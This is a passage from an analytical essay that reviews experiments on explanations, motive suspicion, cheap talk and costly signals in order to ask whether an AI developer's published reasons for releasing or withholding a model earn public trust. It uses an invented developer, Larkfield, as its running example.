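Participants gave a company with the worst version of everything a grade of about 2.9, and a full explanation alone raised that to about 4.7. The 0.02 for specially designed data could easily be due to chance. In a second task, participants chose between two companies that each had a single strength. In 72 per cent of cases, they picked the company that gave a full explanation. They preferred it even to the benevolent company, though only by 57.5 per cent to 42.5.

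Explanation and benevolence also reinforced each other. A company with the best version of both scored about 0.4 points higher than the two separate effects would predict. Prissé and colleagues take this to mean that people believe what a company says about itself when its actions are consistent with it. Five statements give forty such combinations, and about two of them would appear significant at the usual threshold by chance. This one passed a much stricter threshold, so it is probably real.

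Selective explanations earned nearly half the benefit of full ones, which is encouraging for a developer that must keep some of its evidence from attackers. They earned 0.2 points less when the company's technology could handle certain complex environments rather than only standard ones, though they still did clearly better than no explanation. Prissé and colleagues suggest that a partial account can look like an attempt to hide something, but this is a guess about an odd pattern.

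But participants only read one sentence saying that the company provided explanations, and never saw one. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a reputation for explaining, and a company with a bad explanation would have earned the same 1.82 points. The explanations were also about how the technology worked, whereas justifying a release decision means explaining why some people may use a model and others may not. The companies were invented, so participants had no past conduct to hold against them. The participants came from Telegram groups for people willing to take part in experiments, and their average age was 32.

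The format probably exaggerated the effect as well. Someone who grades forty companies in a row, with only five lines changing, will soon notice which ones explain nothing and may guess what the researchers are interested in. Outside an experiment, people usually hear about one company at a time, with their attention on something else.

### Two versions of a blog post

In August 2025, for *The responsibility to inform* (Xu and Dong, 2026), 270 people in the United States and 275 in China each read one of two blog posts by BrightPathAI, an invented company. The detailed post described the training data, admitted the product's known limitations, linked to user forums and public consultations, and explained how an independent ethics board and an appeals process worked. The vague post praised the product and promised responsible innovation. The two posts differed in much the same way as Larkfield's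 two announcements, although neither post was about a release decision.

Xu and Dong then measured what they call readiness by asking twelve questions about whether readers understood the product, felt able to use it and were willing to try it. Readiness is closer to acceptance than to trust, since a person may be ready to use a product from a company they distrust.

Readers of the detailed post rated the company's communication as more transparent on a seven-point scale (5.86 versus 4.54 in the US, and 5.87 versus 3.96 in China). Xu and Dong estimated that the post improved readers' impressions of the company, which raised readiness by 0.97 points in the US and 1.56 in China. The impression that the company gave substantial information contributed most (0.55 and 0.91 points), followed by the impression that it was accountable (0.26 and 0.39). The impression that it welcomed participation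 made no statistically significant difference in either country.

In the US, the detailed post made readers about 0.66 points more ready to use the product overall. Its effect apart from these improved impressions was negative, lowering readiness by 0.31 points. Xu and Dong do not explain this loss. The frank list of limitations may have put some people off, in which case a developer that describes its model's dangers honestly should expect some people to be less willing to use it.

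The null result for participation is weaker than it appears because the detailed post added information, accountability and invitations together. The breakdown of the post's effect therefore relies on readers' ratings of the company on each, and readers who liked BrightPathAI may have rated it highly on all three. Comparing posts that differed only in their invitations would be a better test. The Chinese participants were also a convenience sample, 93 per cent of them with degrees, so the larger effect among them does not show that explanations work better in China.

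Americans who thought companies were responsible for governing AI were harder to impress with a detailed post, but their readiness depended more on how substantive they found it. Xu and Dong found no such pattern in China.

*AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms* (2025) measured trust in the company behind an AI system. This two-by-two online experiment varied how transparent the system was about its algorithm (high or low) and how much the issue involved participants (a lot or a little). People who dislike AI in general tend to trust the company less, but transparency weakened that link, particularly when people felt involved in the issue. *Beyond the code*, a related experiment with 537 participants, also found that signalling transparency improved users' relations with the company. So explanations can apparently reduce how much wariness of AI lowers trust in a company,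 though this may not hold for people who doubt a particular company's motives.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* that transparency has had inconsistent effects on users' trust, which suggests that it matters only in some conditions. They built a fake dating site whose AI did better or worse than its users expected. Penn State's *To explain or not?* reports that users' interest in how the system worked depended on whether it had met their expectations. If the same holds for developers' decisions, people will want reasons most when a developer does something unexpected, such as cancelling a model a few days before they hoped to get it.

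### Open research on genetically modified crops

Genetically modified organisms (GMOs) raise a similar trust problem, because few shoppers understand the technology and much of the safety data comes from organisations that profit from it. Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2018), in *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions*, tested whether open research practices would help. They analysed responses from 1,097 Americans who had each read a short press release. In the main groups, the release announced a more nutritious soybean and came from either an invented company, Virens, or an invented agricultural college at the University of Pennsylvania.

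Half of these groups read general pledges, such as a promise of "making wise decisions". The other half read that the organisation now registered its studies in advance, published its data and explained its analysis methods. Other groups read about Monsanto, a real company, or about a baseball conference.

The open practices raised the organisation's credibility only slightly, by the equivalent of four to five points on a 100-point scale. Readers were also a little less sceptical of the researchers and ranked them a little higher for knowledge and ethics. But the open practices had no significant effect on readers' views of the researchers' competence or benevolence, two of the three qualities on which trust depends in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model.

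People's existing views on the safety, risks and benefits of GMOs, and whether they avoided GM food, explained about 27 per cent of the variation in how credible they found the organisation. Whether the organisation was a university or a company explained 3.4 per cent, and its research practices explained less than 1 per cent. Openness helped the company about as much as it helped the university, so it did not close the credibility gap between them.

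Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Landrum and colleagues excluded 94 people, roughly a quarter of those given the version describing open practices, because they failed to recognise the practices afterwards. The other groups had no equivalent test. The remaining readers of the open version were therefore unusually attentive, whereas the audience for a real press release includes people who skim it.

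Landrum and colleagues also found a likely reason for the weak response. Nearly half of participants believed that scientists had to publish their data, and only a fifth knew that they did not. Someone who thinks openness is compulsory will see nothing special in an organisation's announcement that it is being open. An AI developer faces the same problem if its readers assume that every company publishes its safety tests.

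Although this experiment was about soybeans, it is a better guide than the one in Singapore to how much a published explanation will raise trust in a developer. Each participant read one announcement, from one organisation, on a subject about which many already had opinions. People in the Singapore experiment valued explanation when a researcher put it in front of them, but Landrum and colleagues show how much of that value can disappear when the explanation is a paragraph in a press release.

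### Excuses and justifications

Researchers who study fairness at work have looked more closely at which kinds of explanation succeed. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) distinguishes excuses, justifications and apologies. Someone making an excuse admits that an event was bad but denies responsibility for it. Someone offering a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the event was as bad as it seems, often by appealing to a higher goal. Someone apologizing accepts responsibility and admits the harm.

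Suppose a hospital complains that it cannot get Heron, Larkfield's model for finding security flaws. Larkfield would be making an excuse if it replied that a government order left it no choice, and offering a justification if it replied that the restriction protects hospitals from attackers. "Justification" is narrower here than in "public justification", since a company's published reasons can include excuses.

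*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined the results of 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected whether people thought they had been treated fairly and how they behaved, for instance whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Excuses worked better than justifications. Explanations also helped more when the outcome was unfavourable, as it is for anyone a developer refuses access.

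Shaw and colleagues had used fairness theory to predict that excuses would work better than justifications. The theory holds that people blame someone who could and should have acted differently. A believable excuse convinces listeners that the person could not have acted differently, so there is nobody to blame. A justification leaves listeners to decide whether the higher goal was worth the harm to them.

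The main arguments for withholding GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview were justifications, because each company said it chose to withhold the model and that this protected people. The usual argument from competition is partly an excuse, because the developer claims that rivals forced the release. If the results from workplaces carry over, people could accept "someone else will release one anyway" more readily than it deserves.

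They may not carry over, because excuses do not always work best. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study of company replies to customer complaints, in which customers reacted better to replies that accepted responsibility, such as apologies and justifications, than to replies that denied it. The researchers reasoned that people who write to complain have already decided who is to blame, as critics of a release decision usually have. In another experiment, participants found a manager who shifted responsibility to others more likeable but weaker as a leader. A developer that asks to be trusted with a dangerous technology needs to look as if it is in charge.

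The quality of an explanation may matter more than its type. *Explanations*, an experiment on how firms respond to service failures, found that apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers judged the explanation to be good. A bad explanation can be worse than none. In one of the experiments that Bobocel and Zdaniuk review, observers who heard an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy thought the policy less fair than observers who heard no explanation. In another, people who received bad news with a polite message or an apology that lacked substance thought it less fair, and were more likely to suspect manipulation, than people who received the bad news alone.

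These results are evidence against making announcements like Larkfield's original one, which said it would revisit its decision "as our safeguards improve". They also suggest that giving an explanation can be worse than giving none. Larkfield might have been better off saying only that Heron would go to forty firms.

In many workplace studies outside the laboratory, employees who say management explained a decision adequately also tend to think the decision was fair. This doesn't show that explanations raise trust, because employees who already trust their managers are more likely to find an explanation adequate. In a hospital that was changing how its nurses worked, nurses believed management's explanation more readily if they trusted management, and also if their colleagues believed it. Trust may therefore make employees more satisfied with explanations, as well as the other way round,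 and only experiments that assign explanations at random can separate the two effects.

### Reasons after a closed-door decision

Developers make release decisions in private and publish their reasons afterwards, if at all. Political scientists have compared this arrangement with more open ones. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues gave people different descriptions of decisions at a school and asked whether they accepted the decision-making procedure.

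People were more willing to accept the procedure if they could see the reasoning behind the decision. Careful reasons given after a closed-door decision could raise acceptance significantly. Showing the whole process raised acceptance further only when the participants argued respectfully and rationally, which real committees do not always do. De Fine Licht and colleagues call the idea that more transparency simply brings more legitimacy "rather naïve".

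The school experiment shows that people may accept a decision without a record of how it was made, so a developer may be able to gain acceptance with a good blog post, even if it keeps its meetings private. But readers who see only the reasons published afterwards cannot tell whether those reasons led to the decision. Lazar's answer to the sceptic depends on a record made at the time. The experiment does not show that people are right to accept a decision without one.

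School decisions also involve lower stakes than releasing a model that could help someone attack a hospital. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that transparency is less effective when a decision trades human life or well-being against something else. Many people find such trades themselves offensive, and explaining them openly makes them harder to ignore. If a developer published its estimate of how many attacks a release would cause and weighed it against the hours of work the model would save, it would meet Daniels's demand for publicity but might well lose support as a result.

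### An experiment on release decisions

None of these experiments varied the reasons a developer gives for releasing or withholding a model. A new experiment could tell half of the participants that Larkfield had restricted Heron to forty security firms, and the other half that it had released Heron to everyone. Each participant would also read one of five explanations for the decision.

| Explanation | What Larkfield says |
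|---|---|
| None | Only what it has decided |
| Padding | General promises, at the same length as the full justification |
| Excuse | A government order required the restriction, or a rival's plans forced the release |
| Thin justification | Heron is more dangerous, or more useful, than Larkfield's earlier models |
| Full justification | The risk and benefit, test results compared with what attackers already have, the alternatives, who decided, and what would change the decision |

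The experiment would need ten groups, one for each combination of the two decisions and five explanations. Landrum and colleagues found an effect on credibility of about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. Each group would need about 400 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, so the experiment would need about 4,000 people. The experiments on BrightPathAI had fewer than 300 in each country.

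Participants would say separately whether the decision was right, whether Larkfield had given good reasons for it, and whether they accepted the decision. They would also rate Larkfield's ability, benevolence and integrity. Because participants give up nothing by answering on a scale, the researchers could then offer everyone a small bonus and let them donate part of it to a campaign to overturn the decision.

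The comparison between padding and the full justification would be the most informative. If padding did just as well, people would be rewarding the appearance of openness, and a developer could earn their trust without deserving it. If the full version beat both padding and the thin version, readers would be responding to the evidence. The full justification might also persuade people that Larkfield had reasoned well without changing their view of its goodwill, as happened when GMO researchers used open research practices.

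One objection is that nobody has anything at stake in Heron. A developer could address this by running a version of the experiment on real applicants, such as the security professionals who apply to Anthropic for its restricted models. It could randomly assign rejected applicants to receive either a bare refusal or the true reasons along with what would change the decision. It could then count how many in each group appealed, complained or stopped being customers.

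Research on job applicants offers a precedent. Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions*, pooled 26 samples with 3,481 people, partly to find out whether laboratory results hold in real hiring. A developer testing its own explanations would have an interest in the result and could quietly drop a study that showed they had no effect, so it would need to register the plan publicly beforehand and let someone else analyse the data.

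## What does suspicion of a developer's motives do to its explanation?

Most of the experiments on explanation used an invented company, whose motives participants had little reason to doubt. Many readers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations already doubt those companies' motives. Someone who believes that a developer mainly wants money will look for a financial motive behind whatever it says about safety.

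### How much distrust is there?

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States for Anthropic, which published the results as the first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 19 per cent for state and local governments, 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 per cent for independent experts.

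The other 85 per cent include people who answered "don't know", so they are not all hostile to AI companies. The question was also about who should decide, not whether people believe what a company says. Someone could accept Anthropic's test results for a model and still think, like Lazar, that a company should not decide alone. The roughly 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other people did, but 74 per cent of them still wanted the government involved, compared with 71 per cent of Americans overall.

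Anthropic had an interest in these results. The 15 per cent figure is embarrassing for an AI company, so Anthropic seems to have had little reason to exaggerate it. But the company reported the public's support for regulation alongside a reminder of its own proposals for mandatory safety testing, and a suspicious reader could take the whole survey as lobbying.

Academic researchers with no AI model to sell also found distrust of AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analysed a February 2025 survey in which the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,716 American adults to rate scientists on a five-point scale. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, slightly below the 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was about twice as large for trustworthiness (2.97 versus 3.56)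 and for sharing the respondent's values (2.67 versus 3.19). AI scientists' worst score was 2.33, on whether their work has unintended consequences.

In terms of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, people seem to doubt the goodwill and honesty of AI scientists more than their ability. A developer that answers distrust with more test results is therefore addressing the smaller doubt. Many AI scientists work at universities, so the ratings are only a rough guide to what people think of companies. But the ratings had not improved since 2024. Liberals and conservatives also disagreed much less about AI scientists than about scientists in general, so a developer can't dismiss the distrust as partisan.

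In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He argued that people had for decades suspected companies and governments of trying to exploit them, and that AI was the latest example (Ma, 2026). He also rejected the idea of a "glitzy marketing campaign", because most people now think it is deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer, and he thought that only actually curing it would work (Willison, 2026).

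The surveys support part of this diagnosis. Governments scored nearly as badly as AI companies, which fits a general distrust of institutions. But people also rated AI scientists below other scientists, so some of the distrust is specific to AI, and neither survey tested whether developers' warnings had added to it. The diagnosis was also convenient for Amodei, whose own warnings others blamed for the distrust. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* noted that his post appeared as Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that its backers expected to value the company at $2 trillion. The Next Web was reading the post the way Amodei had said the public reads every statement, by looking for the motive behind it.

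### From discounting to suspicion

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle, under which people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when they can see another that would also explain it. If a friend praises a restaurant, you assume the food is good, but you become less sure when you learn that the friend's sister owns it.

A simple calculation shows how large the discount should be. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that Larkfield, the invented company, cares enough about safety to withhold Heron for that reason, and an independent, even chance that it would withhold Heron to make money. Either motive would be enough. The reader then starts with four equally likely possibilities: both motives, safety alone, money alone, or neither.

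When Larkfield withholds Heron, the reader can rule out the case in which it has neither a safety motive nor a commercial one. Safety is a motive in two of the three remaining cases, so the reader's belief in it rises from one half to two thirds. The reader then learns that the forty security firms are paying a high price for access, and becomes certain of the commercial motive. This leaves only "both" and "money alone", so belief in the safety motive falls back to one half.

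After the discount, the decision is no longer evidence that Larkfield cares about safety, but the reader has no more reason to doubt that it does than before the announcement. If Larkfield would have withheld Heron only when it had both motives, there would be no discount, because the decision would be evidence of both. Critics who treat proof of a commercial motive as proof that the safety motive is fake go well beyond what Kelley's principle supports.

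Suspicion can do more harm than just making people discount an explanation. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, a psychology thesis from Leiden University, explains that people first form their own idea of why an organisation acted, and then compare it with the reason the organisation gives. If they expected a selfish motive and hear only a public-spirited one, they may conclude that the organisation is hiding something, and think less of it for dishonesty as well as for selfishness.

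Terwel also found that doubts about honesty and doubts about ability had different effects in experiments on carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and buries it underground. When people thought an organisation was incompetent, its opinion of the technology did not affect theirs, but when they thought it lacked integrity, they liked the technology less if the organisation supported it than if the organisation opposed it. If this carries over to AI, a developer with a reputation for dishonesty could make some readers more convinced that its model is harmless by announcing that the model is too dangerous to release.

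### Energy companies with environmental reasons

Carbon capture suits research on motives because a company can support it to protect the climate, to make money, or both. In a survey for Terwel's thesis, 264 people in the Netherlands each rated a real organisation involved in the technology. They trusted environmental groups more than industrial companies (5.02 versus 4.27 on a seven-point scale), even though they rated the two as equally competent. The motives people attributed to each kind of organisation accounted for the difference in trust.

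*Just say what they expect you to say* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009) tested whether companies can reduce suspicion by talking about the environment. Each of 78 students at Leiden read an argument for carbon capture, supposedly from either environmental groups or industrial companies. The argument was either environmental (the new power plants would cause less acidification) or economic (the technology would increase Dutch exports). Students in a pilot study had found the two arguments about equally credible.

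Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument matched the motive that students expected and 3.55 when it did not, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The clearest effect was that students found the environmental groups less honest when the groups talked about exports. Students found companies slightly more honest when they gave the economic argument (3.58 versus 3.03), but this difference could easily have been due to chance. This evidence alone does not show that companies lose trust by giving public-spirited reasons.

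A follow-up in the thesis, with 51 students, produced a much clearer result. All the students read arguments from industrial companies, and every version contained two arguments so that no company appeared to have more to say than another.

| Arguments the companies gave | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Two economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
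| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Companies that gave only environmental arguments did worst on both measures. Adding an economic argument raised trust by more than a point, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of companies that gave only economic arguments. The students apparently objected to the environmental argument only when companies gave it without mentioning money. But each version had only about 17 readers, and effects from such small groups often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment.

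Terwel applies the finding to the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell wanted to sink in the Atlantic in 1995. Shell had concluded that the environmental risks were negligible. Greenpeace campaigned against the plan as dangerous and as the cheap option for Shell, and public opposition forced the company to drop it. Terwel thinks that sinking the structure was probably better than dismantling it on land, and that more people would have accepted the plan if Shell had admitted that it would also save money. Nobody can test this now, but the case does show how a company's financial interest can lead the public to reject its plan even when its risk assessment is correct.

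### When does it help to admit self-interest?

A 2003 experiment by the marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier suggests that the effect of suspicion on an explanation depends on what the audience has already noticed. According to *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003), 160 students at a university on the US West Coast read about good works by unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sports clothes or health insurance. The software company, for example, encouraged its employees to teach people to use computers. In one version, it said only that it hoped to help solve a major social problem. In another, it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software.

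Forehand and Grier also varied how obvious it was that the company would benefit. When the benefit was obvious, students rated companies lower on qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity if they did not mention it, while admitting it did not appear to lower their ratings. But among students who had not noticed the self-interest, companies that admitted it did worse than those that didn't. This second effect seems to have been small, since MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* describes companies with unsuspecting customers as only "marginally better off" if they mention just the social benefits.

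Later research makes the advice to be candid less certain. In 2015 de Vries and colleagues reported three experiments, with 157 people in total, on a fictional oil company investing in carbon capture. People suspected the company of greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than it is, more often when it gave an environmental reason than when it said it wanted profit. Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated one of these experiments in Norway with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and did not find the effect. In the original, suspicion of greenwashing averaged 4.96 for the environmental reason and 3.65 for profit. In the replication, the averages were 4.30 and 4.41.

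Løhre and colleagues also asked people how much they liked the company. Ratings were lowest when the company gave profit as its only reason, about half a point lower than when it gave the environmental reason and 0.4 points lower than when it gave both. The researchers suggest that a dispute over a planned storage site in the Netherlands may have made participants in 2010 more sensitive to which reason the company gave. Their own participants were mostly young people whom business students had recruited from among their friends and acquaintances, so the sample may have been unusually friendly to business.

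Profit alone did well in the Dutch experiments but was the least liked reason in the Norwegian one, while a mixture of reasons did reasonably well in both countries. Research on "tainted altruism" suggests that mixing motives can backfire. Løhre and colleagues report that Makov and Newman found in 2016 that people thought less of a company's environmental initiative if it was also profitable. Those experiments used companies such as Patagonia, a clothing brand known for its environmental work, whereas people don't expect an oil company to be selfless. A developer known for safety may be more like Patagonia, in which case talking about money could hurt it more than it would an oil company.

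### Two announcements about Heron

Suppose that Larkfield is choosing between two ways to announce that it will withhold Heron from general use. One gives safety as the only reason:

> Heron could help criminals break into hospitals and banks, so we are giving it to forty selected security firms. Protecting the public comes first.

The other admits that Larkfield will benefit:

> Heron could help criminals break into hospitals and banks, so we are limiting access to forty selected security firms. This is also good for our business, because the firms pay us for access and the restriction will probably make Heron more sought after.

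Both describe the same risk and the same decision. None of these experiments involved an AI company or a product that a company was withholding, so the following claims about how people would respond are inferences from research on carbon capture and corporate good works.

A reader who already suspects Larkfield would probably think the second announcement more honest. The first leaves out the motive this reader has in mind, and its closing line about protecting the public makes the omission more noticeable. A reader who has never thought about Larkfield's finances would probably prefer the first, and might be put off by the second.

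Larkfield's best choice therefore depends on what share of its readers are suspicious. If the admission raises trust by one point among suspicious readers and lowers it by half a point among the rest, it raises average trust when more than a third of readers are suspicious. Those numbers are made up, but the Public Record gives some reason to think a developer's audience would pass such a threshold. People who follow AI closely enough to read a release announcement are also likely to know about prices and investors. Press coverage of Fable 5's release, for example, mentioned Anthropic's plan to list on the stock market.

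Larkfield should still give the safety reason. In the Singapore experiment, people rated companies higher if they wanted to benefit society, and in Norway people liked a company less when it mentioned only profit. Readers in the carbon capture experiments lost nothing when the company profited, but Larkfield profits from an arrangement that denies some hospitals access to Heron. Telling staff at one of those hospitals that the restriction is good for business could make them angrier.

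The experiments measured whether people trusted a company that admitted self-interest, but not whether the company deserved that trust. A cynical company could publish the second announcement as easily as an honest one, and could admit to a modest commercial benefit to hide a larger one. If every developer added a sentence about its business interests, readers would soon learn to ignore it.

### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

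Critics argued, first about GPT-2 and again about Mythos Preview, that the developer was issuing warnings in order to profit from them and was probably exaggerating. They reasoned that a dangerous model must be a powerful one, that power attracts investors, customers and officials, and that the developer knew this.

Much of this is plausible. A claim that a model can break into banks is also a claim about how good the model is, and such claims do attract attention. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, wrote in May that Mythos had made Amodei a rare sight, in a week when Anthropic had arranged for him to meet 50 heads of large European companies. The charge also explains why developers tend to publicise dangers that reflect well on their engineers, and rarely hold launch events to announce failures such as bad medical advice.

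But warnings can also drive customers away, as the title of Olson's article suggests. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) treated Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem as a problem in itself. It would be odd for an airline to promote its flights by discussing crashes. Whether fear helps an AI company probably depends on the audience. The same warning may suggest to an investor that the technology is valuable and to a hospital manager that it is risky to install. In the Public Record, the people who used AI most were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. Enthusiasts may have been less worried to begin with, so this doesn't show that worry reduces use, but it also doesn't support the idea that fear attracts ordinary users.

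On jobs, at least, developers became less alarming as they prepared to sell shares, the opposite of what we would expect if they exaggerated danger mainly to raise money. Ma recalls that Amodei once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs but had more recently described it as multiplying what workers produce, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had changed his message in a similar way as both companies headed for the stock market. Someone who still suspects a financial motive could reply that job losses frighten voters without impressing investors, so a company trying to attract investment would talk about hacking instead.

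That reply may be correct, but it makes the charge harder to test. If critics treat both a company's warnings and its reassurances as advertising, nothing the company says could count against the charge. The charge would be more useful if critics said in advance what an honest warning would look like. People also expect developers to publish their reasons, then take the publicity as a sign of bad faith.

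Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating danger to obtain regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei answered in August that Anthropic had supported policies that would slow the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Readers can check this answer against the company's record on particular bills, which they can't do with a statement about its intentions.

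The charge also doesn't weaken evidence that is independent of the developer's word. Mozilla repaired flaws in Firefox that Mythos Preview had found, and those flaws existed whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by talking about them. The charge is hard to apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's reasons for scrapping that model were unflattering.

### Why a profitable reason can still be true

A locksmith who says your front door is easy to open would like to sell you a new lock. This is a good reason to be wary, but the locksmith may be right, and you can check by asking someone else to try the door. If that person opens it in ten seconds, you no longer need to consider the locksmith's motive to judge the lock.

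Likewise, whether Heron can break into hospitals depends on what the model does when someone tests it. Larkfield's commercial interest gives it a reason to choose flattering tests and leave out disappointing ones, so outsiders should believe its results less readily when they cannot repeat them. That is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that Larkfield is insincere. People often believe what is profitable for them to believe, so a company's staff may be wrong about a danger without lying.

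Motives matter more for predicting what Larkfield will do later. Keeping Heron scarce currently serves both safety and profit, so the decision doesn't reveal which Larkfield cares about more. Larkfield has promised to widen access if the filter on the public version passes its month of outside attack, but doing so would end the high price the forty firms are paying. At that point, a company that had restricted Heron for safety would have no reason to continue, while one that had done it for money would start to find fault with the filter.

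## When should a sceptic believe a developer that gains from being believed?

Larkfield gains if people think Heron is dangerous, so a sceptic should discount its warning. The sceptic should discount it more the more often a company in Larkfield's position would give the same warning about a harmless model.

### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 companies like Larkfield, each with a new model, and 200 of the models are dangerous (all the numbers here are invented). A reader who knows nothing else would put the chance that any one model is dangerous at 20 per cent. Ninety per cent of the companies with a dangerous model announce that the model is "too dangerous to release". Thirty per cent of those with a harmless model say the same, because the claim attracts investors.

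The reader will then see 180 true announcements (90 per cent of 200) and 240 false ones (30 per cent of 800), so the chance that any one announcement is true is 180 out of 420, or 43 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer: (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.43. The announcement raises the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20 to 43 per cent, but it is still more likely to be false than true.

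Now suppose bluffing becomes so expensive that only 5 per cent of companies with harmless models still try it. False announcements fall from 240 to 40, so the chance that an announcement is true rises to 180 out of 220, or 82 per cent.

Suppose instead that a developer still loses little by bluffing, but someone outside the company tests the model. The test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. It confirms 162 of the true announcements and 24 of the false ones, so a confirmed announcement has an 87 per cent chance of being true. If the test finds no danger, the chance drops to 8 per cent.

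These improvements are easily lost. If Larkfield chose the tasks and supplied the data, the test might confirm half of the bluffs instead of a tenth, and only 57 per cent of confirmed announcements would be true. A cost can also deter honest companies. If only half of those with dangerous models were willing to bear it, the 82 per cent would fall to 71.

The starting estimate also matters, so two reasonable people can see the same evidence and still disagree about Heron. A reader who began at 5 per cent would be at 14 per cent after the original announcement and 59 per cent after the independent test.

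### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests when talking is free and nobody can check what the speaker says. Economists call this cheap talk. In the model, the speaker knows a fact and the listener has to act on it. Both know how far apart their interests are.

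Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An official wants to set a level of caution equal to the danger, while Larkfield wants the level to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level it wants and the level the official sets.

The official can't take an exact figure from Larkfield at face value. If Heron's danger were 0.4, Larkfield would say 0.5. An official who expected this would subtract 0.1, so Larkfield would say 0.6, and soon the official could learn nothing from the figures.

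A less precise message can still be credible. Suppose Larkfield calls a model "mild" if its danger is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. The official responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "serious". If Heron's danger is 0.2, Larkfield would like a response of 0.3. Calling Heron "serious" would raise the response to 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so Larkfield truthfully calls it "mild".

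The further apart the two sides' interests are, the coarser the message has to be.

| How much extra caution Larkfield wants | The most detailed message the official can believe |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Two ranges: 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | Two ranges: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | None |

The dividing line between the two ranges is at 0.5 minus twice the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the line is at 0.1, so "serious" covers nine-tenths of all possible models. When the gap reaches 0.25, the line is at zero, so "serious" covers every model and the official learns nothing from hearing it.

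In this example, Larkfield's reassurances are more informative than its warnings because it wants to sound dangerous. A company eager to sell has the opposite bias. It might call almost any model "safe enough", but people can learn a lot when it admits a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker and listener talk only once, and the speaker risks neither reputational damage nor legal action. Developers risk both, so their words should count for somewhat more than the model implies. The model also assumes that listeners work out the speaker's incentives, and many people don't. In an experiment on military threats in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), 54 per cent of participants believed a threat that had cost nothing to make.

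### Paying to be believed

Speakers can make their claims more credible by accepting a loss that a liar would not accept. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* gives the example of economic sanctions, which hurt the country that imposes them, so a country that cares little about a dispute is unlikely to impose them.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They use Quek's scheme of four costly signals, which sorts costs by when the sender bears them and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. Quek also tested the four signals on a total of 1,707 Americans, who read that one country had threatened another over territory. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country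 was to carry out its threat when the signal had no cost, a small cost or a large cost.

| Signal | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI | Credibility at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does next | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
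| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them by keeping its word | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

A small cost was no better than none for three of the four signals. Only reducible costs helped at both small and high levels, but the participants who read about them started from the lowest score, and at high cost they ended up almost level with those who read about tied hands. If people judge companies the same way, a developer will gain little from a token sacrifice, such as a donation that is tiny relative to its revenue. However, the countries were imaginary and had no past, whereas people judging OpenAI or Anthropic know something of the company's record.

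### OpenAI, Anthropic and a dispute on the board

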